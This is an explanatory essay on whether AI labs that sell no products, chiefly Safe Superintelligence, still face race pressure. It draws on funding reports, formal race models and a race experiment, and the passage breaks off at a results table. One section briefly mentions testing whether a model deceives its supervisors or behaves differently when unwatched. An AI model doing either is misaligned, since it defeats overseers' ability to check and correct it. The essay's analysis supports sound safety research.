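# Race pressure on AI labs that sell no products

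## Labs without products and the claim that they escape the race

A product-free lab is an AI developer that aims to build very capable AI but has no paying customers and relies on investors' money. It trains AI models, the programs that learn from large amounts of data and power chatbots such as ChatGPT, without selling access to them. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, started SSI in June 2024 with Daniel Levy, an OpenAI colleague, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. They planned to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all mental work, and to sell nothing until they had built it.

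Part of the appeal of this plan is safety. Competition gives AI companies a reason to hurry, which leaves them less time to find out whether their models are dangerous. SSI's founders argue that a lab with no products to launch can avoid this. They are right that such a lab has no customers to keep waiting, but a rival can still get to superintelligence first, and it is an open question whether the lab has any less reason to worry about that.

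### How a lab with nothing to sell pays its bills

The main costs are researchers and compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and became a commercial enterprise "to pay the bills", according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Hetzner (2024) recalled this history in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman* when SSI launched, and noted that SSI's founders had not made clear how they would cover their own bills or earn their investors a return.

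Investors have funded SSI so far. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and by February 2025 it was heading for a valuation above $30 billion (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's new AI startup*). It raised $2 billion in the next round although, as the technology site The Decoder observed, it had no product or stated business model. Google supplies SSI with chips and is also an investor, and the chipmaker Nvidia invested a further large sum in July 2026.

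The venture firm Leonis Capital studied 119 start-ups of this general kind in a report that appeared in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* ("When valuation becomes a recruiting tool", 2026). Investors had put $94.3 billion into the start-ups since 2024, and most of the companies had no revenue. The money goes on compute and researchers' pay, and revenue follows the research, if it comes at all. Leonis compares this with biotechnology, where investors also fund years of research before anyone can sell a drug. But a biotech company takes its drug through clinical trials in numbered phases, and investors can reprice the company after each one. An AI start-up has no such schedule, so its price depends on who founded it, who is willing to join and how eagerly other investors are bidding. The editors' introduction to the Chinese version describes the investment as a bet on which group will reach the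 next jump in capability first. If they are right, the investors whose money frees a lab from needing customers also have an interest in it moving quickly.

### Which labs qualify in December 2026

Journalists call these start-ups "neolabs". *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) applies the word to companies that do research before building products. The term is looser than "product-free lab". Leonis's 119 neolabs include robotics companies and companies that apply AI to science, and some neolabs have customers. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) puts the share of neolabs with something on sale at under 35 percent.

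A lab without products can also start selling them. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had released anything. It has since launched a service, Tinker, and a model, Inkling, and by September 2026 its sales were reportedly running at more than $100 million a year.

Four well-funded labs still come close to the definition. SSI is the largest, though its total funding is uncertain. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts it at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia, while Rojas gives $8 billion. Flapping Airplanes and AMI Labs, the AI scientist Yann LeCun's company, are on Stanciuc's list of neolabs. The fourth, Mirendil, builds AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) to do AI research. Rojas (2026), in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch*, reported its latest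 round in November.

| Lab | Money raised | Stated aim | Anything on sale | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7–8 billion | Safe superintelligence, with no earlier product | Nothing | Globes, Rojas |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | Training AI with less data and compute | Nothing yet, but it plans to sell its technology | Stanciuc |
| Mirendil | $1.2 billion | Agents that do the work of an entire AI lab | Unclear; no disclosed revenue | Rojas |
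| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | World models, AI that predicts how its surroundings change | Unclear; research comes before products | Stanciuc |

SSI is the only clear case of a lab that aims at superintelligence and sells no product, so for now the evidence about such labs comes largely from one unusual company. In August 2026 Globes reported an investor's claim that SSI would launch its first model within days, but in late October Rojas wrote that it had still released neither research nor a product. Flapping Airplanes sells nothing either, but its goal is cheaper AI rather than superintelligence, and its co-founder Asher Spector talks openly about how much money a 10 percent gain from every chip would be worth. Mirendil has a platform, Lor, that runs OpenAI's and Anthropic's models next to its own, so it does its research partly with the products of labs that sell them. Two more companies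 may belong in the table: Recursive Superintelligence, which Rojas ranks among the best-funded new labs, and Discovery Loop, which the engineer Jeff Dean founded after leaving Google and which was planning a $1 billion round in September.

### What SSI's founders promised

The founders of Safe Superintelligence (SSI) wrote on its website that the company has "one goal and one product" and that its business model keeps safety, security and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". Sutskever told Bloomberg that SSI would do nothing else until it had built superintelligence and would not be "stuck in a competitive rat race", according to excerpts in GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. By "safe" he meant what nuclear engineers mean by the word, not the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety".

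In the same statement, SSI says it plans to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while making sure that its safety "always remains ahead". This is compatible with the founders' claim of insulation from commercial pressure, which covers only short-term pressures such as launch dates, quarterly sales and customer demands. They did not write that other labs' progress would not affect them, or that they would be content to come second. Sutskever probably meant the contest for customers when he used the phrase "rat race", since the same sentence mentions the burden of "a large and complicated product", though the phrase could be read more broadly.

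A lab with no rivals might still hurry because it expects superintelligence to cure diseases, so a wish to go fast does not prove that a lab is racing. The important part of SSI's promise is the condition that safety stays ahead, which is easy to meet while the safety work is going well. It is harder to meet if SSI could make its models much more capable, its safety work is not ready, and another lab is closing in. The founders gave no rule for that case and did not explain how anyone would measure whether safety was ahead.

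### Product competition and race pressure

Product competition is rivalry for customers and revenue through released models and services. A company is responding to product competition when it brings a launch forward because a competitor has announced one, or when it moves researchers onto a subscription service because users are leaving. Race pressure is any reward for reaching a capability sooner than a rival, whether or not the lab sells anything on the way. Product competition usually creates race pressure, since the company with the better model tends to win the customers. Race pressure could also reach a lab without customers through three channels.

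Rivals' progress can put pressure on a lab even if it has no revenue to protect. If the people at a lab believe that their competitors are careless, they have a reason to build advanced AI first, and the more they care about safety, the stronger this reason may be. News that a competitor has trained a much better model could be enough to make such a lab reconsider its schedule, even if the competitor never releases the model.

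Labs without products can also face race pressure because they need researchers and compute. Good researchers can move to a lab that looks more likely to succeed, and a lab without revenue has to go back to investors, usually with some sign of progress, whenever it wants a bigger computer. When Nvidia invested in July 2026, SSI announced that its research had become "worth scaling" and that it would multiply its compute by ten within twelve months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Investors may ask for products too. Globes reported an estimate that some of SSI's backers were pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch, but it did not name them. If the estimate is right, these investors are exposing SSI to some of the product competition that their funding was meant to keep out.

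The remaining source of race pressure is the prize, meaning what the first lab to reach superintelligence gains over later ones. In a winner-take-all race, the first lab gets nearly everything, so labs might take large risks for a lead of a few weeks. They have much less reason to hurry if later labs can catch up within months and do almost as well. A lab without products may be more exposed to this pressure than one that sells them. An AI company with millions of subscribers still has a business if it reaches superintelligence second. SSI's founders plan for superintelligence to be its only product, so if SSI came second, it would have nothing else to sell and would face a competitor that already had superintelligence.

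### What a lab gives up when it hurries

Race pressure can reduce a lab's safety margin, which is the time, staff, compute and testing it spends on safety beyond what it needs to make progress. Suppose a lab has just finished a model and has the chips ready for a training run ten times as large. Before starting, twenty researchers spend six weeks testing whether the current model deceives its supervisors and whether it behaves differently when it seems that nobody is watching. The larger run would have gone just as well without these tests, so the six weeks and the researchers' time belong to the safety margin. Repairing a fault that makes the model ignore instructions would not count, because the lab would do that anyway to get a useful model.

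If a rival increases its compute tenfold in a year, as SSI says it will, and does so at a steady rate, its compute grows by about 30 percent during the six weeks of tests (10^(6/52) ≈ 1.3). Whether this matters depends on the prize and on how close the two labs are, not on whether either has customers.

A safety margin can also be a share of a lab's compute. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute to the safety team that Sutskever led with Jan Leike. Leike resigned in May 2024 and accused the company of breaking the promise, as Hetzner recounts. OpenAI was both selling products and trying to stay ahead of other labs, so the episode cannot show whether commercial pressure or race pressure was responsible.

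Giving up products protects one part of the margin. A lab that releases nothing has no launch date, so it has no pre-launch tests to cut short. It can still cut the tests before the next training run and the tests before internal use, which means running a model inside the lab that built it, before or without any release. A capable model could write much of a lab's code and plan its experiments without any outsider using it. There would be no customers to notice if the lab had skipped the tests.

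One way to protect the rest would be a rule that limits speed or risk for every lab in the race. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for something like this. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on a ceiling for how intelligent their systems may become, and to have safeguards in place before anyone moves up a level. Under such a rule the rival in the example would also have to stop for tests, so the careful lab would lose little or no ground by taking the six weeks. A lab under no race pressure could take the six weeks without such a rule.

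### Three possible answers

Giving up products might remove race pressure altogether. It would if labs hurry mainly because of customers, and if worries about who gets to superintelligence first have little effect on their month-to-month decisions. In that case, a lab without products should stick to its plans when a rival announces an advance, and should sometimes postpone a training run for safety reasons even though it has the money and chips to go ahead. SSI publishes almost nothing, and The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, notes that even its investors have seen little of its research, so the lack of reports that it has cut corners is very weak evidence that it hasn't.

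Having no products might also make no difference to race pressure. If the prize is large and rivals are close, revenue along the way may matter little to any lab, even those that earn it. Labs with and without products should then react to a rival's progress in much the same way, and people should cut corners as often in other races where nobody sells anything as in commercial ones. Comparing labs directly requires some care, because founders who turn down revenue for the sake of safety were probably more cautious to begin with. If their lab keeps a larger safety margin, the founders' caution may be the reason, rather than the lack of products.

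Alternatively, a lab without products might still face pressure, but from investors, chip suppliers and its own best researchers instead of customers. It might have fewer deadlines, with more depending on each one, and the total pressure could be higher or lower than at a lab with customers. This view would be more plausible if a lab ignored its rivals' launches but rearranged its research before a funding round or a delivery of chips, or if it kept a generous safety margin for years and cut it in the last months, when it believed that superintelligence was close and that somebody else might get there first.

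## What race models predict when nothing is sold on the way

Economists study races with mathematical models in which each competitor decides how much risk to take, knowing that the others face the same decision. In several of these models nobody earns anything before the finish, so every competitor is in the position of a lab without products. If the competitors still cut safety to get ahead, they do so for the prize alone. Experiments are needed to test whether real people behave this way, but the models can show which assumptions make competitors hurry, and which of those assumptions change when a lab gives up its products.

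### A race with one prize and no sales

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number representing its talent and resources, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

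A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If another team succeeds, it receives 1 − e, where e is how much it loses because somebody else won. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The payoff has no term for customers or for income before the finish.

Suppose that every team knows how capable the others are. The leader is ahead of the next team by an amount Δ and has chosen safety level s. The follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. If it goes just below, it wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower gets s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

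s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give this formula for the case of full information.

Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the follower has e = 0.6, a safe second place is worth 0.4 to it, and the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as it gets by staying behind (0.5 × 0.4). If the follower has e = 1, second place is worth nothing to it, and the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 70 percent, although neither team's capability has changed.

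Armstrong and colleagues assume the same e for every team, but only the follower's e appears in the derivation. The effect of a lab without products therefore depends on its position in the race. Suppose SSI is second to a company with a large business. SSI has nothing else to sell, so its e may be close to 1, and the company has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. If SSI leads instead, the company in second place has a business to fall back on, and SSI can be more careful. So a lab that gives up products may make the race more dangerous for everyone while it is behind, even if it never takes the lead.

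The weak point in this argument is that e covers more than money. SSI's founders might be happy for another lab to build superintelligence safely, and their e would then be low, whatever their investors stood to lose. However, the follower in the model knows exactly how careful the leader is. Suppose instead that the leader has chosen 0.5, but a follower with e = 0.6 believes the figure is only 0.3. The follower expects 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 from staying behind and 0.2 from overtaking, so it overtakes. It does so even though it estimates that its own project is more dangerous than the leader's. Founders who distrust their rivals can therefore race even if they have no interest in profit.

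More teams usually raise the risk of disaster. With full information, e = 1, and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give an average disaster risk of 70 percent for two teams and 85 percent for five. The risk rises because the gap between the two best teams shrinks as teams join. The exception is a race in which each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many others.

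### Li Gan's estimate of the pressure

The teams in *Racing to the precipice* make a single choice, and the model has no calendar. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works in months and puts numbers on the pressure to hurry. Three equal labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a further 5 percent and customers get the rest, but the labs' payoffs include no income from these customers. Each lab tries to maximise

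(chance that no lab causes a catastrophe) × (discount for arriving later) × (B + Πp).

B is what every surviving lab has at the end, whether or not it won. Π is the prize, which in this model is commercial leadership after the takeoff period, and p is the lab's probability of winning it. A head start raises p by an amount that depends on a parameter, κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would win 55 percent of the time.

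Slowing down costs a lab time and some of its chance at the prize. In return, safety research has longer to make progress before each new level of capability. Gan measures the danger as a hazard that accumulates over the takeoff period (a total of about 1.39 corresponds to a 75 percent probability of catastrophe) and asks how much of it an extra month of delay would have to remove before a lab would accept the delay. This amount is the lab's "hurdle". For N racing labs it is

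Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The discount rate r, 0.25 percent a month, measures how much less the same reward is worth if it arrives a month later. It appears N times because of what Gan calls the hazard externality. If one of three labs waits a month, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as it would if all three waited, but that lab bears the full loss from its own delay. It therefore requires three times as large a reduction per month, which makes this part of the hurdle 0.75 percent.

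The rest of the hurdle comes from the contest for the prize. A lab that waits loses ground to each of its N − 1 rivals, and κ determines how much. The prize's share of everything the labs could own at the end is π = Π/(Π + NB), which Gan assumes to be one half. With three labs, this part of the hurdle is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent, and the whole hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. If a common rule sets every lab's research share, no lab falls behind by waiting and the full reduction in hazard counts, so the hurdle is only r, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab therefore turns down delays up to 33 times as worthwhile as the minimum a common rule would accept.

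| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts the full hazard of its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

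Gan gives no length for the case with a 33 percent risk, and the 37 months come from the model's formula for arrival dates. The table shows that the share of the danger due to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If the contest ends first, risk falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total drop to 6 percent. If the labs first start to count the full hazard of their own research, risk falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total drop. The two causes reinforce each other, since a lab that ignores two thirds of the hazard has more to gain from every month it saves. Gan's average for the contest's share over both orders is 65 percent.

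The model contains no product revenue, so none of this danger is due to it. In the model, a lab with millions of subscribers would choose the same speed as a lab with none. This supports the view that race pressure can exist without customers. Measuring how much pressure customers add would require adding current revenue to the payoffs and comparing the results.

The figures also depend heavily on what Gan assumed. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The model's racing speed is therefore an input, and it mostly explains why the contest makes up so much of the hurdle. Discounting and the hazard externality come to 0.75 percent a month, far too little to explain labs that race this fast, so the contest has to account for the rest. No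 value of κ produces labs that choose 50 percent if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent.

Gan repeats the calculation with a full-speed risk of 25 percent instead of 75. The hurdle falls to 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. The contest now accounts for 69 percent of the gap if it is counted first and 20 percent if it is counted second, an average of 44 percent. So if AI is only moderately dangerous, more of the gap comes from labs ignoring each other's losses and less from the prize, and giving up products addresses neither cause.

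The common rule in the table is also extreme, since spending 0.06 percent of compute on research is close to stopping. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, the best research share is 7.7 percent, with a 47 percent risk of catastrophe. That risk is still much lower than 75 percent, but far higher than 6 percent.

### When second place is worth nothing

In Gan's model, labs that lose the race still keep B. When π is one half, the prize is 3B, so the winner ends up with 4B. SSI has no other product, so if it lost, it might keep much less than a quarter of what the winner gets.

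Gan does not work out what happens when losers keep nothing, but the formula can illustrate it. If B is zero, then π = 1. If κ stays the same, the hurdle is 0.75 + (7.5 × 2) = 15.75 percent a month, nearly double the original figure. The table applies the same calculation to other values of π. The research shares and risks in the first three rows are Gan's.

| Prize share π | What a loser has, compared with the winner | Hurdle per month | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
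|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Half as much | 4.5% | 8% | 49% |
| 0.50 | A quarter as much | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.75 | A tenth as much | 12.0% | 95% | 81% |
| 1.00 | Nothing | 15.8% | 95%, presumably | 81%, presumably |

The labs reach the ceiling of 95 percent (everything except the 5 percent for safety) well before second place becomes worthless, so the last step doesn't change their speed. It could still affect their willingness to pause. A lab with a hurdle of 15.8 percent would be harder to persuade than one with a hurdle of 12 percent, because the pause would have to remove more of the danger.

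These figures apply when all three labs are in the same position. If only one lab has nothing to fall back on, and it is level with its two rivals, calculating its payoffs separately still gives 15.8 percent, while the rivals stay at 8.3 percent. If SSI is in this situation, refusing to sell anything has roughly doubled the pressure on it to hurry.

SSI's position may be less stark than this. A lab that comes second still has its researchers, chips and unpublished methods, and another company might pay a lot for them. It could also start selling products, as Thinking Machines Lab did. κ, which represents how far future customers will favour whoever arrives first, could be different for a company that starts without customers. An established company that arrived a few months late could still offer its superintelligence to existing subscribers, while a newcomer would have none and might need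 the head start more.

How much second place is worth to real labs is an empirical question, and a lab without products has one advantage in Gan's model. In the baseline, each lab uses 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, who add nothing to its payoff. Gan remarks that a lab free to choose would move this compute into safety research. SSI, which has no subscribers, could do that more easily than a company that depends on them. If all three labs devoted 25 percent of their compute to safety instead of 5, the risk from racing would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. It would fall further if the labs didn't also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which they do because a month of delay is now less valuable. Under a common rule, the same safety share gives a risk of about 4 percent.

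All of these figures are for labs that are level with one another. In *Racing to the precipice*, a leader with a big enough lead can be completely safe and still win, and a lab that is hopelessly behind puts no pressure on anyone. Economists found something similar in patent races, which are the oldest models of competition without sales. Companies in a patent race spend money on research, often for years, and the first to finish gets the patent. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, trace this literature back to Loury in 1979 and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz in 1980, who related the number of competitors to the speed of research and had each company make a single investment decision. In later models, such as Harris and Vickers's, companies can watch each other's progress. A company that falls behind may then get discouraged and invest less, or it may find a way to leapfrog the leader.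 In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which is about states rather than companies, a state that is behind and not very capable likewise doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. So a lab without products might feel little race pressure for years and then a great deal once it had a realistic chance of winning.

Patent models leave out the danger of a catastrophe that hurts everyone, and it matters who bears the risk. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents an evolutionary model, in which labs copy strategies that have worked for others. Labs must complete a set number of development rounds to reach supremacy in some area of AI. A safe lab spends resources on safety in each round and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe lab skips that spending and moves faster. If unsafe labs are one and a half times as fast, they finish a six-round race two rounds early and a hundred-round race 33 rounds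 early. The risk falls only on the lab that takes it, so a careful lab can hope that its careless rivals will fail before they finish. A rival's failure doesn't help the careful lab if the danger is a catastrophe for everyone, as in Gan's model.

### One careful lab among several

SSI's founders could decide to go slowly anyway, and having no customers would make that easier. Gan calculates that if one of the three labs cuts its research share from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, the limit under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the limit applied to all three labs. If the careful lab cuts its share only to 10 percent, the probability falls to 68 percent. The model assumes that the labs are equally large, and a smaller lab would presumably achieve less.

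Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more hopeful about how rivals respond. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They explain in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, that if one company can convincingly commit to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. When three labs are nearly level and one shows slight restraint, the others slow down if the prize is more than three times B and speed up if it is less. Gan's main case lies exactly on the boundary. The commitment matters in both papers, and SSI's promise to keep safety ahead may not be definite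 enough for a rival to rely on.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also show that once the market in their model passes a critical size, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for each firm, yet none drops out. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable, and it doesn't require any sales before then. Investors normally delay a project when a mistake would be very costly, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if the winner gets a large advantage and everyone shares the ruin, the players go ahead however large the catastrophe would be.

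These results suggest that founding another lab, even a careful one, may increase race pressure. In Gan's model, with the prize fixed at three times B, the hurdle is 5.0 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four. Research takes 11 percent of compute with two labs, 50 percent with three and the ceiling of 95 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues agree that splitting the same resources among more firms pushes them towards speed. If they are right, SSI's founders added to the race pressure on other labs by starting the company, unless SSI's own caution outweighed the effect of adding a competitor.

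Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of players. In that model, each player decides how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful in the contest that follows, but only the loosest player's choice affects the chance of catastrophe. Two players are the worst case, provided that they value winning much less than they fear the catastrophe. With more players, each gains less from a small relaxation because it is less likely to change who wins. Gan's model behaves somewhat similarly when each new lab brings its own fixed amount of hazard instead of a share of a fixed total. The contest's part of the hurdle then peaks at three labs and falls beyond that, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated because more labs are adding to it.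 The effect of one more lab therefore depends on where the danger comes from, which can't be determined from these models.

Polborn also finds that in any equilibrium (where nobody gains by changing their own choice alone) in which the players don't randomise, they all choose the same level of restriction, even if some care far less about winning than others. The loosest player sets the risk, so a player that is stricter gives up some of its chance of winning without making the world safer. How loose everyone can be depends on the most reckless player. If a small technical advantage is nearly certain to decide the contest, all the players drop their restrictions completely, even when the prize is tiny compared with the catastrophe. In this model, a lab that gave up products to care less about winning would still act like its most aggressive competitor. This result depends on the assumption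 that only the loosest lab affects the risk. In Gan's model, every lab adds some hazard, so one lab's restraint always removes some.

Gan uses the same reasoning to criticize the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab in the model gains as much from speeding up as it did before, and the race is just as fast. The audits could still reduce risk by making labs devote more compute to safety. If they raised every lab's share to 25 percent, the risk would be the 54 percent mentioned above, compared with 4 percent if the labs also agreed on speed. Gan doesn't assess how well the audits would work. SSI isn't one of the six companies, but by this reasoning signing the accord would not have reduced the race pressure on it.

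### When capability pays along the way

Not every model supports the idea that race pressure survives without sales. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race with no finish line. Their two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm's capability can. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm can race, pause or keep pace with safety knowledge.

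Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the safe speed as a fraction of top speed. If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain a safe pace, and both always going at top speed is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either outcome is possible. The thresholds differ because firms that slow down together are spared the damage from each other's progress, so each has a net loss proportional to α − β, while a firm that slows down alone has a loss proportional to α.

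In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, which puts the two values at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so both firms would be better off at a safe pace. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced too. Each firm would slow down if it believed that the other would.

Taken literally, this model implies that SSI faces no race pressure, because all the pressure comes from profits during the race, and a lab without products has none for a rival to take. But Fudenberg and Koh didn't design the model for such a lab. SSI's investors expect profits later, and a rival's progress can reduce those too. A lab should escape much of the pressure by staying out of the market if the main reward for AI comes gradually, as each better AI system attracts more business, but Gan's model should be closer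 to the truth if the reward comes mostly at the end, with superintelligence.

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, suggests that products could make restraint easier. In its model, a firm advances until it decides to stop for good. Stopping ends the risk from further development, but the firm keeps earning money from the technology it has already built. A company with a popular chatbot could do this for a long time. A lab that has never sold anything would have no income after it stopped, so it would have to launch a product or find investors willing to fund a lab that had given up its goal. Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss such a lab, but in their model a firm can accept stopping only because its existing technology still brings in income.

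### What labs know about their rivals

A lab that releases nothing also reveals very little, because customers and competitors can't test its models. To see whether this kind of secrecy makes a race safer, Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas for two teams. In the first column of results, the teams lose little from coming second, and taking risks counts for a lot toward winning. In the second, coming second is as bad as a disaster, and capability counts for more.

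| What each team knows | Disaster risk, e = 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.4 | Disaster risk, e = 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, even about itself | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 82% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 73% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is always safest, but a lab that can test its own models can't realistically remain ignorant. Between the other two cases, the effect of secrecy depends on the race. Teams that can see each other may discover that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut precautions, or that they are close and drop their precautions to get ahead.

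Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck to this model. Their competitors are two states, and the one with the better score is more likely to win but not certain to. How much more likely depends on what they call decisiveness. For example, a state whose score is higher by 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and over 99 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 50. They found that openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when small leads are highly decisive. In other races, the calming effect of learning that one is far ahead or far behind outweighs the danger of openness. So for a lab like SSI, secrecy protects safety if a lead of a few weeks decides the winner, and it probably does harm otherwise.

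Secrecy causes a different problem if the labs are trying to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* considers firms that keep new models internal for a fixed time before the public and competitors see them. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can race for that long before its rival notices. If safety advances at half of top speed and models stay hidden for a year, the firm gains a lead worth six months of full-speed work. When the danger from racing is moderate, the firms can't sustain a safe pace if the delay exceeds a certain length. A lab that plans to release nothing before superintelligence has the longest delay possible. This version of the game assumes that hidden models carry no risk until release, but internal use is one of the main dangers at a lab without products. Including that danger would give rivals even more reason to want to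 know what such a lab is doing.

*Racing to Ruin* also models the decision to stop. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. If firms find out too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Trust matters too, because a firm that thinks its rival would probably never stop under any circumstances keeps racing however good its information is. At middling levels of trust, faster information can even make things worse for a while, because each firm prefers to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

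Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, given access to a lab's internal work, could shorten the delay. A lab could agree to this without selling or releasing anything.

A more radical remedy in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its capability research immediately. All the labs would then work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so the race would end. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone else's, so each lab would have to take into account all the danger it added. The labs would then slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone imposing one. Gan warns that in practice publication is delayed, labs keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read the results too. SSI has given up the revenue that other labs compete for, but because it keeps its research private, it could still gain the private lead that makes racing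 worthwhile in Gan's model.

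## Experiments and scientific races with no customers

Economists and psychologists have tested how people behave in a race by paying volunteers to compete in small ones. Academic scientists also race to make discoveries, and the winner gets credit rather than sales. Most of the people in these races had no customers, so if they still hurried when a rival was close, product competition can't have been the reason.

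### Safe and Unsafe moves in a two-player race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment most like the formal models. Strangers paired online each played a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

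Only players who won or tied a race could suffer a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

Players also earned points in each round. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 more points per round whatever the other player did, so winning the race wasn't the only reason to choose it. But this advantage adds up to only about 13 points over nine rounds, the expected length of a race, compared with 100 for winning. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round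 race under these rules.

| How the race goes | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| The player chooses Unsafe once, and the rival never does | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| The player always chooses Safe, and the rival always chooses Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

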